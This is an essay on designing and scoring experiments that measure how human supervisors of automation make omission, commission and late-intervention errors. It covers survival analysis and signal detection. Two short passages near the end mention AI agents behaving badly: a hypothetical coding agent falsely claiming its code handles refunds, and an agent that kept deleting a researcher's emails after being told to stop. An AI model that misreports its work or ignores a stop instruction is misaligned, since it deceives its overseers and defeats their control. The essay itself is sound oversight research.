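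Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021), in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, describe a case where this condition did not hold. They asked 96 people to supervise a modified car on a test track. For half of them, the vehicle ahead swerved away and revealed another that had slowed from 40 to 20 mph. Several of these drivers watched the road but did not brake, because they wanted to "see what the car would do." The car's adaptive cruise control then slowed it down. These drivers took a risk but did not make omission errors, because the automation had not failed.

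A commission error requires a wrong instruction that another display contradicts. The experimenter should mix wrong instructions with correct ones of the same kind, or people could avoid every commission error by refusing every instruction of that kind. Skitka's flight experiment had three types of event: passing a marked point, one gauge in the red, and three gauges in the red. Each type accounted for two of the six silent failures and two of the six wrong instructions, so the type of event alone did not warn people of an error.

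To produce late interventions, an experiment needs a problem that develops gradually and a target response time well before the problem becomes irreversible. Skitka's students had 10 seconds to respond to a gauge but no earlier target, so a response after 9 seconds counted the same as one after 2.

*Adaptive Automation and Cue Invocation* (Gartenberg, Breslow and colleagues, 2013) used a more suitable task. Students supervised five simulated drones and steered them around hazards that kept changing position. Hazards could not appear within about 50 pixels of a drone, and the drones flew at 5.2 pixels per second, so students always had nearly 10 seconds before any damage, and often much longer. A flashing cue marked the dangerous hazards.

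The researchers divided the students' failures into three types. Some students never looked at the hazard, some looked too late, and some looked in time but dealt with something else first. When cues came early, more students looked in time but dealt with something else first. When cues came late, more looked too late or never looked. An experimenter who chooses when a cue appears therefore also influences which error people make.

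All three types of error ended in damage. To find responses that succeeded but came late, an experimenter would have to time the successful responses and compare them with a target time. The controls must also work throughout the task. In the drone task, students could not steer while they were searching a photograph for a target, so the software may have caused some of their delays.

### Why a single yes-or-no decision is not enough

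In many studies of AI advice, people see a case, receive a suggestion and give an answer, as in the aircraft task with the West Point cadets. This design works well for commission errors. But it cannot reveal whether people would have noticed a problem unprompted, because they know from the question that a decision is needed. It can't produce a late intervention either, because nothing gets worse while they think. Timing the answers would identify slow responses, but it wouldn't show whether they came too late to prevent harm.

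One solution is to give people a separate control that they can use at any time. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which 60 people checked an aid's judgements about scratches on phone screens and could press a "Failure" button whenever they thought the aid had become less reliable. The button presses showed who never reported a decline and how long the others took. To study late intervention, the task would also need a deadline after which a report no longer helped.

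### A drive with false and missed requests

*From Awareness to Intent* says that most driving research has studied requests to take over, not silent failures. *Towards Context-Aware Modeling of Situation Awareness in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Avetisyan, Yang and Zhou, 2024) included both. Participants played Tetris on a tablet while a simulated car drove itself, and took over when they heard a request. Each person did two drives, in an order that varied between people. One drive had four correct requests. The other had a correct request, a false request, a hazard with no request and another correct request, always in that order. The researchers had warned everyone that the car might miss hazards or make unnecessary requests.

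Because drivers could see the road, the unannounced hazard could produce an omission error and the false request a commission error. The researchers used the drives to build a model that predicts situation awareness, not to count takeover errors. Counting them would require several changes to the experiment.

Obeying a false request was not clearly an error, because the drivers had been asked to be ready to take over at every request, and taking over on a clear road does little harm. To make it a clear error, the experiment would have to instruct drivers to check the road first and penalize needless takeovers. Half of the drivers should also meet the unannounced hazard before the false request, because a false request might make people more watchful. Drivers also had to rate their own situation awareness every 30 seconds, which may have reminded them to look up from the game.

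If a driver did not respond to a request within seven seconds, the car stopped. An experimenter could treat the seven-second limit as the point of no return and set an earlier target of, say, four seconds. A takeover at five seconds would then count as a late success. The unannounced hazard would need its own target and point of no return, measured from when the hazard became visible.

### What makes the errors appear

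Realistic failure rates are usually impractical. If the tank's sensor sticks once in 100 runs and each run takes six minutes, a participant would wait 10 hours on average for one failure. Experimenters therefore either make failures much more common, which gives people more reason to check, or stage a single failure for each person.

The experiment should begin with a period of reliable operation, so that people learn what to expect. Tan's participants had at least 60 practice trials with the aid before its reliability could fall. This period may not need to be long, since Manzey's students followed a wrong diagnosis about as often after 5 correct ones as after 20. People also need a competing task, because they catch most failures when they have nothing else to do.

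The independent display must be accurate, and participants must know that it is. The experimenter also needs to know when participants look at it. Eye trackers record this without changing the task, but they often fail. Gartenberg and colleagues lost 7 of 29 participants to eye-tracking problems, and Avetisyan and colleagues lost 23 of 67 to faults in their body sensors and simulator. A display that stays covered until participants click on it gives a more reliable record, but clicking takes more effort than glancing, so participants may check it less.

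Instructions about a system's reliability can also affect how people supervise it. Russell and colleagues told some drivers that they might need to intervene "in rare circumstances" and others that they probably would need to, and separately varied the car's actual steering ability. On public roads, the odds that drivers had their hands off the wheel most of the time were about three times as high in the "rare circumstances" group, regardless of the car's ability. The estimate is imprecise, and the instructions had no clear effect on how quickly drivers dealt with the later surprise. Experimenters should also check that participants have understood the instructions, because three of the 40 students with an aid in Skitka's experiment said afterwards that it was 100% reliable, although they had been told otherwise.

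An unaided control group shows how many problems people would have missed without the automation. That number is hard to guess. Experiments from the 1970s, reviewed by the US research organisation MITRE, disagreed about whether people detect failures better when controlling a system by hand or when watching it run automatically.

Finally, the automation must work correctly on some trials, so that participants have the chance to intervene unnecessarily. In a third of Tan's scenarios, the aid never became less reliable. The table shows how often a typical participant would have pressed the "Failure" button within 100 trials, calculated from the researchers' statistical model.

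| Fall in the aid's reliability | Aid that started at 75% | Aid that started at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 percentage points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 percentage points | 91% | 94% |

The top row suggests that people were just more willing to press the button when the aid was poor to begin with. From the middle row alone, a reader might conclude instead that they were better at detecting a small decline.

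### The first surprise

A failure changes how people behave afterwards. Russell and colleagues staged their surprise failure on the seventh of 12 trials. On later trials, the share of time drivers spent looking away from the road fell by about 3 percentage points, and by 8 points when they had a video to watch. The odds that their hands were off the wheel most of the time fell by about half. Their trust ratings did not change significantly, so a questionnaire alone would have missed the effect.

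Every driver had a surprise, so practice or tiredness may explain part of the change. But the researchers had told drivers that no more surprises were planned, which should have made them less watchful.

Adding successful runs after a failure may not restore the original behaviour. In a study by Manzey and colleagues, students' trust recovered slowly over about 20 correct diagnoses. But students who had seen an early failure opened 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for those who hadn't.

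Each participant therefore provides only one clean observation of how people respond to a first failure. When a failure is silent, people who miss it may also never learn that it happened, so if the experimenter stages a second, only some participants will be on their guard.

The simplest remedy is to recruit more people and stage one failure for each. Suppose an experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in omission errors from 40% to 20% at the usual 5% significance level.

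| Design | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| One failure per person | About 82 |
| Six failures per person, if a person's responses were unrelated to one another | About 14 |
| Six failures per person, if the correlation between a person's responses were 0.3 | About 34 |

The last row is more realistic than the middle one, since somebody who checks carefully once will probably do so again. But the saving has a drawback, because a study with six failures per person mostly measures people who have already seen the system fail. That is the right group to study if the real system fails often. Another remedy is to show everyone a failure during training, which makes participants more alike, but researchers then can't observe how people react to their first unexpected failure.

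An experimenter can also stage two different failures for each person and vary their order. The first shows how people respond when no earlier failure has affected their behaviour, and the second shows how they respond after a surprise. Comparing responses to the first failure still requires just as many people, but each person also provides a second observation.

### A protocol for the tank

This last design suits the tank. The experiment has 252 people in three groups of 84. Two groups supervise the controller, and the third fills the tank without it. Everyone also has to manually keep the level in a second tank between two marks.

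Each run lasts six minutes. Water enters at 2 litres per second, and on ordinary runs the inflow pauses at 200 litres for between 20 and 160 seconds while a chemical dissolves. Filling then continues to the mark at 320 litres, where the controller shuts the inlet. Because of these pauses, a display frozen at 200 litres doesn't look suspicious, and only the gauge shows whether the water has stopped or the sensor has stuck. The gauge stays covered until the participant clicks on it, and then shows the level for two seconds.

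| Run | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | Controller works; two runs have a real leak and a correct message | Same as group A |
| 8 | Sensor sticks, with no alarm | False leak message |
| 9–11 | Controller works; one run has a real leak and a correct message | Same as group A |
| 12 | False leak message | Sensor sticks, with no alarm |

Run 8 provides the clean observation. In group A, the sensor sticks 100 seconds into the run, when the water reaches 200 litres, and the inflow does not pause. The target time is 80 seconds after the sensor sticks, and the tank overflows 100 seconds after it sticks. The simulation continues without showing a flood. The experimenter counts any closing of the valve up to 160 seconds after the sensor sticks, so that very late closings are not mistaken for omissions. After 160 seconds, the display has been frozen for longer than any ordinary pause, which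 gives the participant a new cue.

In group B, the inflow pauses for 60 seconds, so the water reaches the fill mark after 220 seconds. Ten seconds later, participants receive a false message that the tank is leaking, with an instruction to open the inlet fully. Anyone who obeys immediately has 40 seconds to notice the mistake and close the inlet. In a real leak, the tank loses 2 litres per second and opening the inlet holds the level steady, so participants can't safely ignore every message. Some runs without a leak also have 60-second pauses, so participants can't tell from the length of a pause whether the tank is leaking.

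Each of the 84 people in a group sees the first seven runs in one of seven orders, with 12 people per order. The orders form a Latin square, in which every run appears once in every position. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes a driving-simulator study that also used a Latin square, to vary which motorcyclist the car failed to detect. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), takeover requests came at a random moment between 30 and 60 seconds into automated driving, so that drivers could not learn when to expect them. The pauses in this experiment vary for the same reason.

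The unaided group has the same gauge and second tank, but must shut the inlet by hand at 320 litres on every run. As in group A, the inflow does not pause on run 8. This group receives no leak messages, because without a message people would have little reason to open the inlet on a full tank.

Participants first train for 20 minutes, practising with the valve and passing a short test. They learn that the controller and its messages are usually right but can be wrong, and that the gauge is always right. They lose 20 points for an overflow and 1 for a needless closing, the same ratio as the earlier costs of $1,000 and $50. They see their score only at the end, since a sudden loss of points would reveal a failure they had missed. With a five-minute break and 15 minutes of questions, the session takes just under two hours.

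Half of each group stops after run 8 and answers questions while the event is fresh in memory. The experimenter asks what the gauge last showed, whether anything went wrong, and why the participant acted or waited. The experimenter then explains that the failure was staged, offers the participant the chance to withdraw their data, and asks them not to tell future participants about it. The other half continues and answers the same questions after run 12.

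If group A responded at the usual speed from the earlier calculation, about 10 of the 84 would close the valve late but before the overflow. That number would be lower if some people never looked at the gauge. The experimenter could get more of these late closures by making the second tank harder to manage just as the sensor sticks.

### Deception

The protocol misleads participants only about the number of runs. Everyone expects 12, but half do only eight. Manzey and colleagues similarly told all 88 students to expect five half-hour blocks, although half did only one. If the students had known when the session would end, they might have guessed that something was about to happen.

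Experimenters do not need to lie about a system's reliability, because people still make errors after being warned that it can fail. Skitka's students made omission and commission errors after such a warning, and some drivers on the Volvo track intervened late even though the researchers had explained that the system had limits. The warning also makes an error easier to identify, because participants cannot say that they had no reason to check.

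Russell and colleagues concealed more from their participants. A safety driver sat in the back seat with a covered second steering wheel, and participants did not know the driver's role. In one of the two surprises, the safety driver used the hidden wheel to steer the car onto the lane marking, so that the automation seemed to have failed. Afterwards, the researchers explained what had happened and asked each participant for consent again. All 96 chose to continue.

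### How realistic should the experiment be?

A test track gives people real motion and some danger, but the danger limits what researchers can observe. Russell's team intervened if a driver had not reacted within six seconds. This happened 13 times, and each case could have been a late intervention or an omission by the driver. In the Volvo experiments, the car could hit the obstacles harmlessly, so the researchers could let events run until impact.

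In a simulator, the experimenter can let every failure run its course. But many simulators do not move, a limitation that *Simulation-based Testing of Foreseeable Misuse by the Driver* (2025) acknowledges. This matters if participants would check the automation against what they physically feel. In the study of aircraft icing that Manzey and colleagues cite, what pilots could feel contradicted the aid's wrong advice. Without that sensation, they might have had nothing to check the advice against, in which case following it would not have been a commission error.

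Experimenters also have to choose between real and staged automation. A real system makes realistic mistakes, but often on difficult cases that people would also get wrong without it. With staged failures, the experimenter can choose problems that people can solve and give everyone the same ones, but the failures may be too easy to spot or unlike any that the real system would produce.

Professionals bring habits and knowledge that students lack, but few researchers could recruit 252 plant operators. Students can learn a good deal if given time. Manzey's first group trained for four and a half hours in one session and passed a test before the experiment. A reasonable compromise is to use students to compare designs or training methods, then repeat the most important comparison with a smaller group of professionals.

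Even professionals would be new to the experimental system. Manzey and colleagues point out that reliance on real automation develops over months or years, while experiments have to reproduce it in hours. They could not tell how this had affected their results. Researchers could investigate this by staging occasional failures in the training simulators that pilots and reactor operators already visit regularly. These people have long experience of the real system, although they probably expect trouble whenever they enter a simulator.

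## How should the three errors be counted and timed?

An experiment like the tank study produces a record of who did what, and when. To turn it into error rates, researchers must decide what to divide the error counts by, how long to wait for a response and when to start timing. These choices can change the results as much as the supervisors' behaviour does.

### What to divide by

Each error can happen only on certain occasions, so each rate needs its own denominator.

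| Rate | What to count | What to divide by |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | Wrong instructions that the supervisor followed | All wrong instructions |
| Omission | Silent failures with no corrective action | All silent failures |
| Lateness | Silent failures with a correct action after the target time | All silent failures |
| Unneeded intervention | Overrides of automation that was working | All runs (or hours) of correct operation |

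Problems that the automation did report need a separate lateness rate, because an alarm makes them easier to notice.

The tumour-cell study by Rosbach and colleagues shows how much the denominator matters. They calculated their automation bias rate of 7% by dividing 38 wrong switches by all 560 aided estimates. Suppose the AI was on the wrong side of the threshold in 160 of those estimates, and the experts had been right on their own in 120 of the 160. They would then have abandoned a correct answer in 38 of 120 cases, or 32%. The denominator also affects comparisons between studies, because a system that is wrong twice as often gives its users twice as many chances to be misled. The researchers note that their 7% resembles the 6% to 11% in other medical studies, but these similar rates may not mean that users behaved similarly.

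An average also doesn't show how errors are spread across people. In Skitka's flight experiment, students followed 65% of the wrong instructions. Skitka reports that only one student followed none of the six and 23% followed all of them, so nearly everyone was susceptible. The average would have been about the same if two-thirds of the students had followed every wrong instruction and the rest had followed none.

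Readers also need to know which cases are missing. The statistics in Skitka's report imply that the comparison of omissions covered 64 of the 80 students, while the comparison of overall performance covered 79. In the simulator study of silent driving failures by Wang and colleagues, 48 drivers faced six failures each, or 288 in all, but the published outcomes add up to 218, of which 186 were takeovers. Depending on what happened in the 70 failures with no published outcome, drivers could have taken over in 65% to 89% of all failures.

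### How long to wait for a response

In Skitka's experiment, a gauge returned to normal after 10 seconds, so a student who looked at it after 11 seconds had nothing left to respond to and was counted as missing the event. But pressing the wrong button within the 10 seconds did not count as an omission error, because any response showed awareness of the event. The omission rate therefore measured whether students noticed a problem quickly, not whether they solved it. A longer window would probably have lowered the rate, and requiring the right button would have raised it or left it unchanged.

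Suppose the tank's sensor sticks silently 40 times. Supervisors close the valve within 80 seconds in 24 cases, after 80 to 100 seconds in 8, and never in the remaining 8.

| Response window | Responses | Counted as omissions | Omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 seconds | 24 | 16 | 40% |
| 100 seconds | 32 | 8 | 20% |

The first rate counts eight supervisors who saved the tank as having done nothing, and the second counts them as having acted on time. Reporting all three results is better: 60% timely, 20% late and 20% with no response.

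The window also needs a starting point. Wang and colleagues started theirs when the hazard, or a sign of it, first became visible, and classed takeovers outside the window as errors. This is reasonable, because a driver who brakes before there is anything to see has intervened unnecessarily, even if a hazard appears a moment later.

### Why the average response time misleads

The next table divides the same 40 failures into 20-second intervals.

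| Seconds after the sensor sticks | Supervisors yet to respond at the start | Responses | Chance of responding in the interval | Share yet to respond at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 40 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 20–40 | 40 | 4 | 10% | 90% |
| 40–60 | 36 | 10 | 28% | 65% |
| 60–80 | 26 | 10 | 38% | 40% |
| 80–100 | 16 | 8 | 50% | 20% |

If each response came in the middle of its interval, the 32 responses took 64 seconds on average. But this average leaves out the eight supervisors who had not responded by 100 seconds. Even if all eight had acted at 100 seconds, the average for the whole group would be 71 seconds.

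Averaging response times only for the people who responded can even make a worse design look better. Suppose a new display caused the eight late supervisors not to respond at all. The average response time would fall to 55 seconds, so the display would seem to make people faster, although it had doubled the number of overflows.

Survival analysis avoids this problem. Medical researchers use it to study how long patients live when some are still alive at the end of the study. They keep these patients in the analysis as "censored" observations, whose survival time is unknown but longer than the study. Similarly, if a supervisor has not closed the valve when recording stops at 100 seconds, the response time is censored and counted as more than 100 seconds. *Analyzing Response Times and Other Types of Time-to-Event Data* (Panis, Schmidt and colleagues, 2020) recommends this approach for psychology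 experiments and warns that discarding trials without a response can make the average too low.

The table is a simple survival analysis. Its fourth column gives the hazard, which is the chance that somebody who has not yet responded will do so in the next interval. The last column multiplies together the chances of not responding in each interval so far. The share still to respond at 80 seconds, for example, is:

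(1 − 4/40) × (1 − 10/36) × (1 − 10/26) = 40%

The hazard can help separate slow supervisors from those who would never have responded. If the experiment continued to 160 seconds and the hazard stayed at 50% per interval, about one of the last eight supervisors would still not have acted. If the hazard fell to zero after 100 seconds, none of the eight would act, even with more time.

In this kind of analysis, the event should be the response itself. *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024) instead uses "unsafe" takeovers, defined as those that took more than 3.55 seconds, so the length of the delay determines whether the event happened. This also changes the meaning of the study's hazard ratio of 2.09 for drivers with two to five years' experience. Normally, it would mean that they took over sooner than other drivers, but here it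 means that they had a higher risk of a slow takeover.

### When observation ends early

If the experimenter's computer fails 50 seconds into a run, survival analysis can still use those 50 seconds. The supervisor is counted as not yet having responded until the computer fails, and is then removed from the calculation. This works because the failure is unrelated to how quickly the supervisor would have acted.

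Recordings from real roads may not meet this condition. Wang and Zhou used survival analysis to estimate how long drivers took to resolve a conflict after taking over from driver assistance. Of 2,031 conflicts, they saw 1,021 resolved within five seconds, and 204 were still unresolved at that point. In another 772, the recording lost track of the vehicle ahead, and in 34 the driver switched the assistance back on.

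The method gives an estimate that 75.5% of conflicts were resolved within five seconds, assuming that those that dropped out would have been resolved at the same rate as the rest. But the vehicle ahead may have disappeared from the data because it turned off the road, which would have ended the conflict, or because the sensor lost it, which would not. The true figure could be anywhere from 50%, if none of the 806 conflicts that dropped out were resolved in time, to 90%, if all of them were. Wang and Zhou acknowledge this uncertainty and note that the ranges around their estimates do not include it.

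### A crash is not a missing observation

After an overflow, nobody can save the tank. Statisticians call an overflow a competing event because it prevents the event of interest from happening. It should therefore be treated differently from a computer failure, even though both end the wait for a response.

Suppose that the inflow varies widely, so that tanks overflow at different times. In another set of 40 stuck sensors, the following happens.

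| Seconds | Tanks still at risk | Saved | Overflowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| 70 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| 80 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 90 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Supervisors saved 25 of the 40 tanks, or 62.5%. But if we treat overflows as ordinary censoring, the estimated share not saved is (1 − 20/40) × (1 − 5/10) = 25%, which implies that supervisors saved 75%. This is only right if the ten tanks that overflowed at 70 seconds had the same chance of being saved at 80 seconds as the others. If we make the opposite mistake and treat rescues as censoring, we estimate that 100% of the tanks overflowed.

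Kim (2024), in *Competing risks data in clinical oncology*, gives a real example with 81 transplant patients. Treating competing events as censoring produced a 58% chance of death from the treatment within three years and a 50% chance of relapse. These add up to 108%, although no patient could count in both groups and some were alive without a relapse. The correct figures were 50% for death from the treatment and 30% for relapse.

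The correct calculation gives what statisticians call the cumulative incidence. Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2004), in *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis*, explain it in two steps. First, calculate the share of cases in which neither event has happened yet. Then, at each time when a rescue occurs, multiply that share by the chance of a rescue and add up the results:

Cumulative incidence of rescue = sum of *S* × *r* / *n*

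*S* is the share of tanks that had neither been saved nor overflowed just before that time, *r* is the number saved at that time, and *n* is the number still at risk. For the tanks, this gives 1 × 20/40 + 0.25 × 5/10 = 62.5%, the same as a simple count. The formula is useful when some runs end for unrelated reasons, such as a computer failure, because a simple count then no longer works.

The 75% figure is instead an estimate of the share of tanks that supervisors would have saved if no tank ever overflowed. It could be useful for studying supervisors' speed, but it assumes that overflows are unrelated to how soon people respond. As Kim points out, this assumption cannot be tested with the data. It may well be wrong for the tank, where the speed of the inflow affects both overflows and response times.

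A wrong action can also compete with a right one. Panis and colleagues therefore advise against analysing the times of correct responses alone. They recommend first analysing when people make any response, and then what share of the responses is correct at each time. This would show, for example, if a louder alarm made supervisors act 20 seconds sooner but also grab the wrong valve more often.

Researchers also shouldn't combine all the errors into one rate. In another of Kim's examples, patients given a milder treatment before a transplant died less often from the treatment (a hazard ratio of 0.57) but relapsed more often (1.71). When Kim combined the two outcomes, there was no significant difference between the treatments. Similarly, a remedy that halved omissions but caused one unneeded intervention for each omission it prevented could look useless, even if omissions did far more harm.

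### When to start and stop the clock

The tank's two supervisors closed the valve 22 seconds apart, but this difference disappears if the clock starts late enough.

| Clock starts when | Timely supervisor | Late supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor sticks | 70 s | 92 s |
| The gauge visibly differs from the display | 60 s | 82 s |
| The supervisor notices | 25 s | 25 s |

The target time must change with the starting point. If the cue becomes visible 10 seconds after the sensor sticks, a target of 80 seconds after the sensor sticks is the same as 70 seconds after the cue becomes visible.

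Measuring response time from an alarm can be badly misleading. In the Tempe crash, the radar detected the pedestrian more than five seconds before the car's alert, and the operator had also looked up before it. She started to steer 0.18 seconds after the alert, which would be a remarkably fast response if timed from there.

Disengagement is also a poor point from which to measure response times. Wang and Zhou found that most drivers who braked or steered had started before the assistance switched off, so their response times would be negative. The researchers instead report how long before or after disengagement the driver first acted.

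Studies that start timing at different points are also hard to combine. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) uses 519 average takeover times from earlier experiments, some measured from a request to take over and others from an event on the road. The study also excludes the slowest average, 19.79 seconds, as an outlier. This lowers the overall average by only about 0.03 seconds, but it removes the only value above 8.7 seconds, which matters for estimating how long the slowest drivers need.

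In ordinary traffic, there may be no clear moment at which to start timing a response. A driver may slow down for a red light before the car ahead brakes, so it makes little sense to measure a response to the braking. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) describes a proposal to start timing when the driver first sees surprising evidence that a response is needed. What counts as surprising depends on what the driver expected, so researchers need a model of those expectations before they can time the response.

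For silent failures, it is usually best to start timing when a usable cue first becomes visible, because nobody could respond before then. Researchers should also record when the fault began, since the time from the fault to the point of no return determines how much danger a delay creates.

Measured response times can also depend on what counts as a response. Liang and colleagues note that researchers generally take a driver's first conscious action to be turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake more than 10% of the way. Wang and colleagues also used 10% for the brake, but required 10 degrees at the wheel. If a driver turned the wheel at a steady 4 degrees per second, the response would be recorded half a second after the turn began under the first rule and 2.5 seconds after it began under the second.

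### What people looked at and checked

Two supervisors who both let a tank overflow may have made different mistakes. Measures of what people did before the outcome, often called process measures, can help distinguish these mistakes.

| Measure | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze | Whether the gauge was in view, and when | Whether the person took in the reading |
| Information opened | Which readings the person asked to see | Whether the person understood them |
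| Checks made | Whether a test could have revealed the fault | Reasoning that left no trace |
| Muscle activity | Whether the person may have been preparing to act | Why the muscles tensed |
| Ratings of confidence or effort | How the person judged their own work | Whether that judgement was right |

The number of checks can be less informative than their quality. In the AI coding study, Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants did some extra checking on about 92% of tasks with a silent defect in the first round and 91% in the second. The share in which their checks led them to recognise the defect rose from 31% to 54%. A record of whether people had checked would not have shown this improvement. But judging whether a check is relevant takes interpretation, and two researchers who independently coded a sample of the participants' behaviour agreed 75% of the time.

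Comparing different people can also produce the opposite result from comparing the same person across tasks. Across all the silent defects, participants moved their eyes to a new point less often when they fixed the defect (147 times per minute) than when they did not (167). But among the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed another, the rate was about 7 per minute higher in the task where they succeeded. The lower rate for fixed defects in the overall comparison may have reflected differences between people who tended to succeed and those who didn't.

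Ratings of thoroughness, by contrast, were useful only for comparing one person's checks with each other. Those 16 participants rated their checking nearly a point higher, on a five-point scale, for the defect they fixed. But people who generally rated themselves highly did not check more than others.

Muscle sensors might help when a crash cuts an action short. Wang and colleagues recorded muscle activity in drivers' arms and legs and detected possible preparation in 190 cases. There were only 186 takeovers, so in at least four cases a driver's muscles tensed without a takeover. These drivers may have been about to act or just shifting in their seats.

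### Noticing faults and being willing to act

A supervisor can avoid omissions by noticing faults better or by intervening at the slightest doubt. We cannot distinguish between the two from the omission rate alone, but we can with signal detection theory if we also know how often the supervisor intervened needlessly.

The theory describes a person by two numbers. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is how well the person tells faults from normal operation. The criterion, *c*, is how much evidence the person wants before acting. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains *d*′ as the distance between the centres of two bell curves, one for the evidence people see when there is a fault and one for when there isn't, measured in standard deviations. The usual formulas are:

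*d*′ = *z*(share of faults caught) − *z*(share of normal runs interrupted)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(share of faults caught) + *z*(share of normal runs interrupted)]

Here *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that *z*(50%) = 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. The table compares three invented supervisors.

| Supervisor | Faults caught | Normal runs interrupted | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
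| Eager | 93% | 31% | 2 | −0.5 |
| Balanced | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| Reluctant | 69% | 7% | 2 | 0.5 |

All three are equally good at telling faults from normal operation. If half of the runs had a fault, the eager and reluctant supervisors would both be right 81% of the time, but most of the eager supervisor's errors would be unneeded interventions and most of the reluctant supervisor's would be omissions. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that studies of AI advice often miss such differences because they measure only accuracy and how often people agree with the AI.

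In the earlier study of scratches on phone screens, people reported a 5-point fall in reliability more often with the poorer aid, but they also gave more false reports with it. Calculating *d*′ from both rates gives roughly 1.0 for the poorer aid and 1.5 for the better one, so people were probably better at detecting the fall with the better aid, even though they reported it less often.

A good supervisor should also use a different criterion after an alarm than during silence, as *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains. The best criterion can be written as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence must be under a fault than under normal operation before the supervisor should act:

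best ratio = (chance of no fault / chance of a fault) × (cost of an unneeded intervention / cost of a missed fault)

With the tank's original self-test, 49% of alarms are real, and the sensor is stuck in one of every 2,000 silent runs. At the earlier costs of $50 and $1,000, the best ratio is about 0.05 after an alarm and 100 during silence. The supervisor should therefore close the valve after an alarm unless the gauge gives strong evidence that nothing is wrong, but needs strong evidence of a fault to close it during silence. Because these ratios are so different, a single criterion calculated from both situations would not describe either one.

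The signal detection formulas above do not account for time, so closing the valve at 70 seconds and at 92 seconds both count as catching the fault. They also require several faults per person, because someone who faces only one catches either 0% or 100% of faults, and *z* is infinite for both. Nor do they measure whether a person can intervene. A supervisor with a broken stop button could have excellent sensitivity but be unable to prevent any harm. Gaube and colleagues apply the theory only to monitoring and treat intervention separately.

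### Borderline cases

Some episodes do not fit neatly into one category, so researchers should decide how to score them before they see the data. The following rules are consistent with the definitions used so far.

| What happened | Score | Also record |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor approved a harmful action that an agent proposed, although other available information showed the problem | Commission error | What the supervisor could have checked |
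| The supervisor accepted an agent's finished work without noticing a defect that the agent had not reported | Omission error | Which checks the supervisor made |
| The supervisor followed wrong advice and then reversed the action | Commission error with recovery | Time until the reversal, and any harm |
| After a silent failure, the supervisor took a wrong action and then the right one | Timely or late, according to the right action | The wrong action, and any harm |
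| The supervisor noticed a silent failure but did nothing | Noticed without acting | Evidence of noticing |
| The supervisor took the right action in time, but the control did not work | Timely intervention, with a control failure | The harm that followed |

An agent's description of its work can change whether a reviewer's mistake counts as an omission or a commission error. Suppose a coding agent writes a billing program that ignores refunds. If the agent says only that it has finished, a reviewer who misses the defect makes an omission error. If the agent says the program handles refunds correctly, and the reviewer accepts this without checking the code, the reviewer makes a commission error by relying on a specific false statement.

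In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, leaving out the four silent defects that participants recognised but could not fix lowers the omission rate from 61% to 55%. A more detailed record would list these four as unsuccessful repairs. Evidence that someone noticed a problem, such as a comment or a question to the agent, should come from the time of the event if possible, because people who learn afterwards that something went wrong may wrongly remember having suspected it.

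An experiment that stops too soon can easily miss a wrong action followed by a right one. Wang and colleagues' simulator paused when the driver first steered or braked, then skipped the rest of the hazard as if the driver had avoided it. Drivers had no chance to correct a wrong first action, and a takeover just before the collision counted as a success. To stop in time at 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared must start braking about 0.9 seconds before it would reach a stationary object. The drivers took over with an average of 1.1 seconds left, so some of the takeovers counted as successes might have ended in a crash unless the driver could swerve.

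When an action comes in time but has no effect, whether the supervisor is at fault depends on the cause. If the supervisor turns the valve handle at 70 seconds and it jams, the supervisor was on time and the equipment failed. The same applies to the researcher who told an agent to stop deleting her emails, only for it to keep deleting them. If the supervisor turns the handle only halfway, the fault is the supervisor's, and the intervention should be recorded at the time the handle reaches the closed position.

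Braking is harder to judge, because the time to collision can keep falling for a while even when the driver is braking hard enough. Suppose a car is 25 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second, so the time to collision is 2.5 seconds. If the car ahead keeps a steady speed, the driver can avoid a collision by braking at just over 2 metres per second squared. But Wang and Zhou show that the time to collision starts to rise only when the braking exceeds the closing speed squared divided by the gap, which here is 10² / 25 = 4 metres per second squared. A driver who brakes steadily at 3 metres per second squared will avoid the car ahead with about 8 metres to spare, although the time to collision will keep falling for about the first second.
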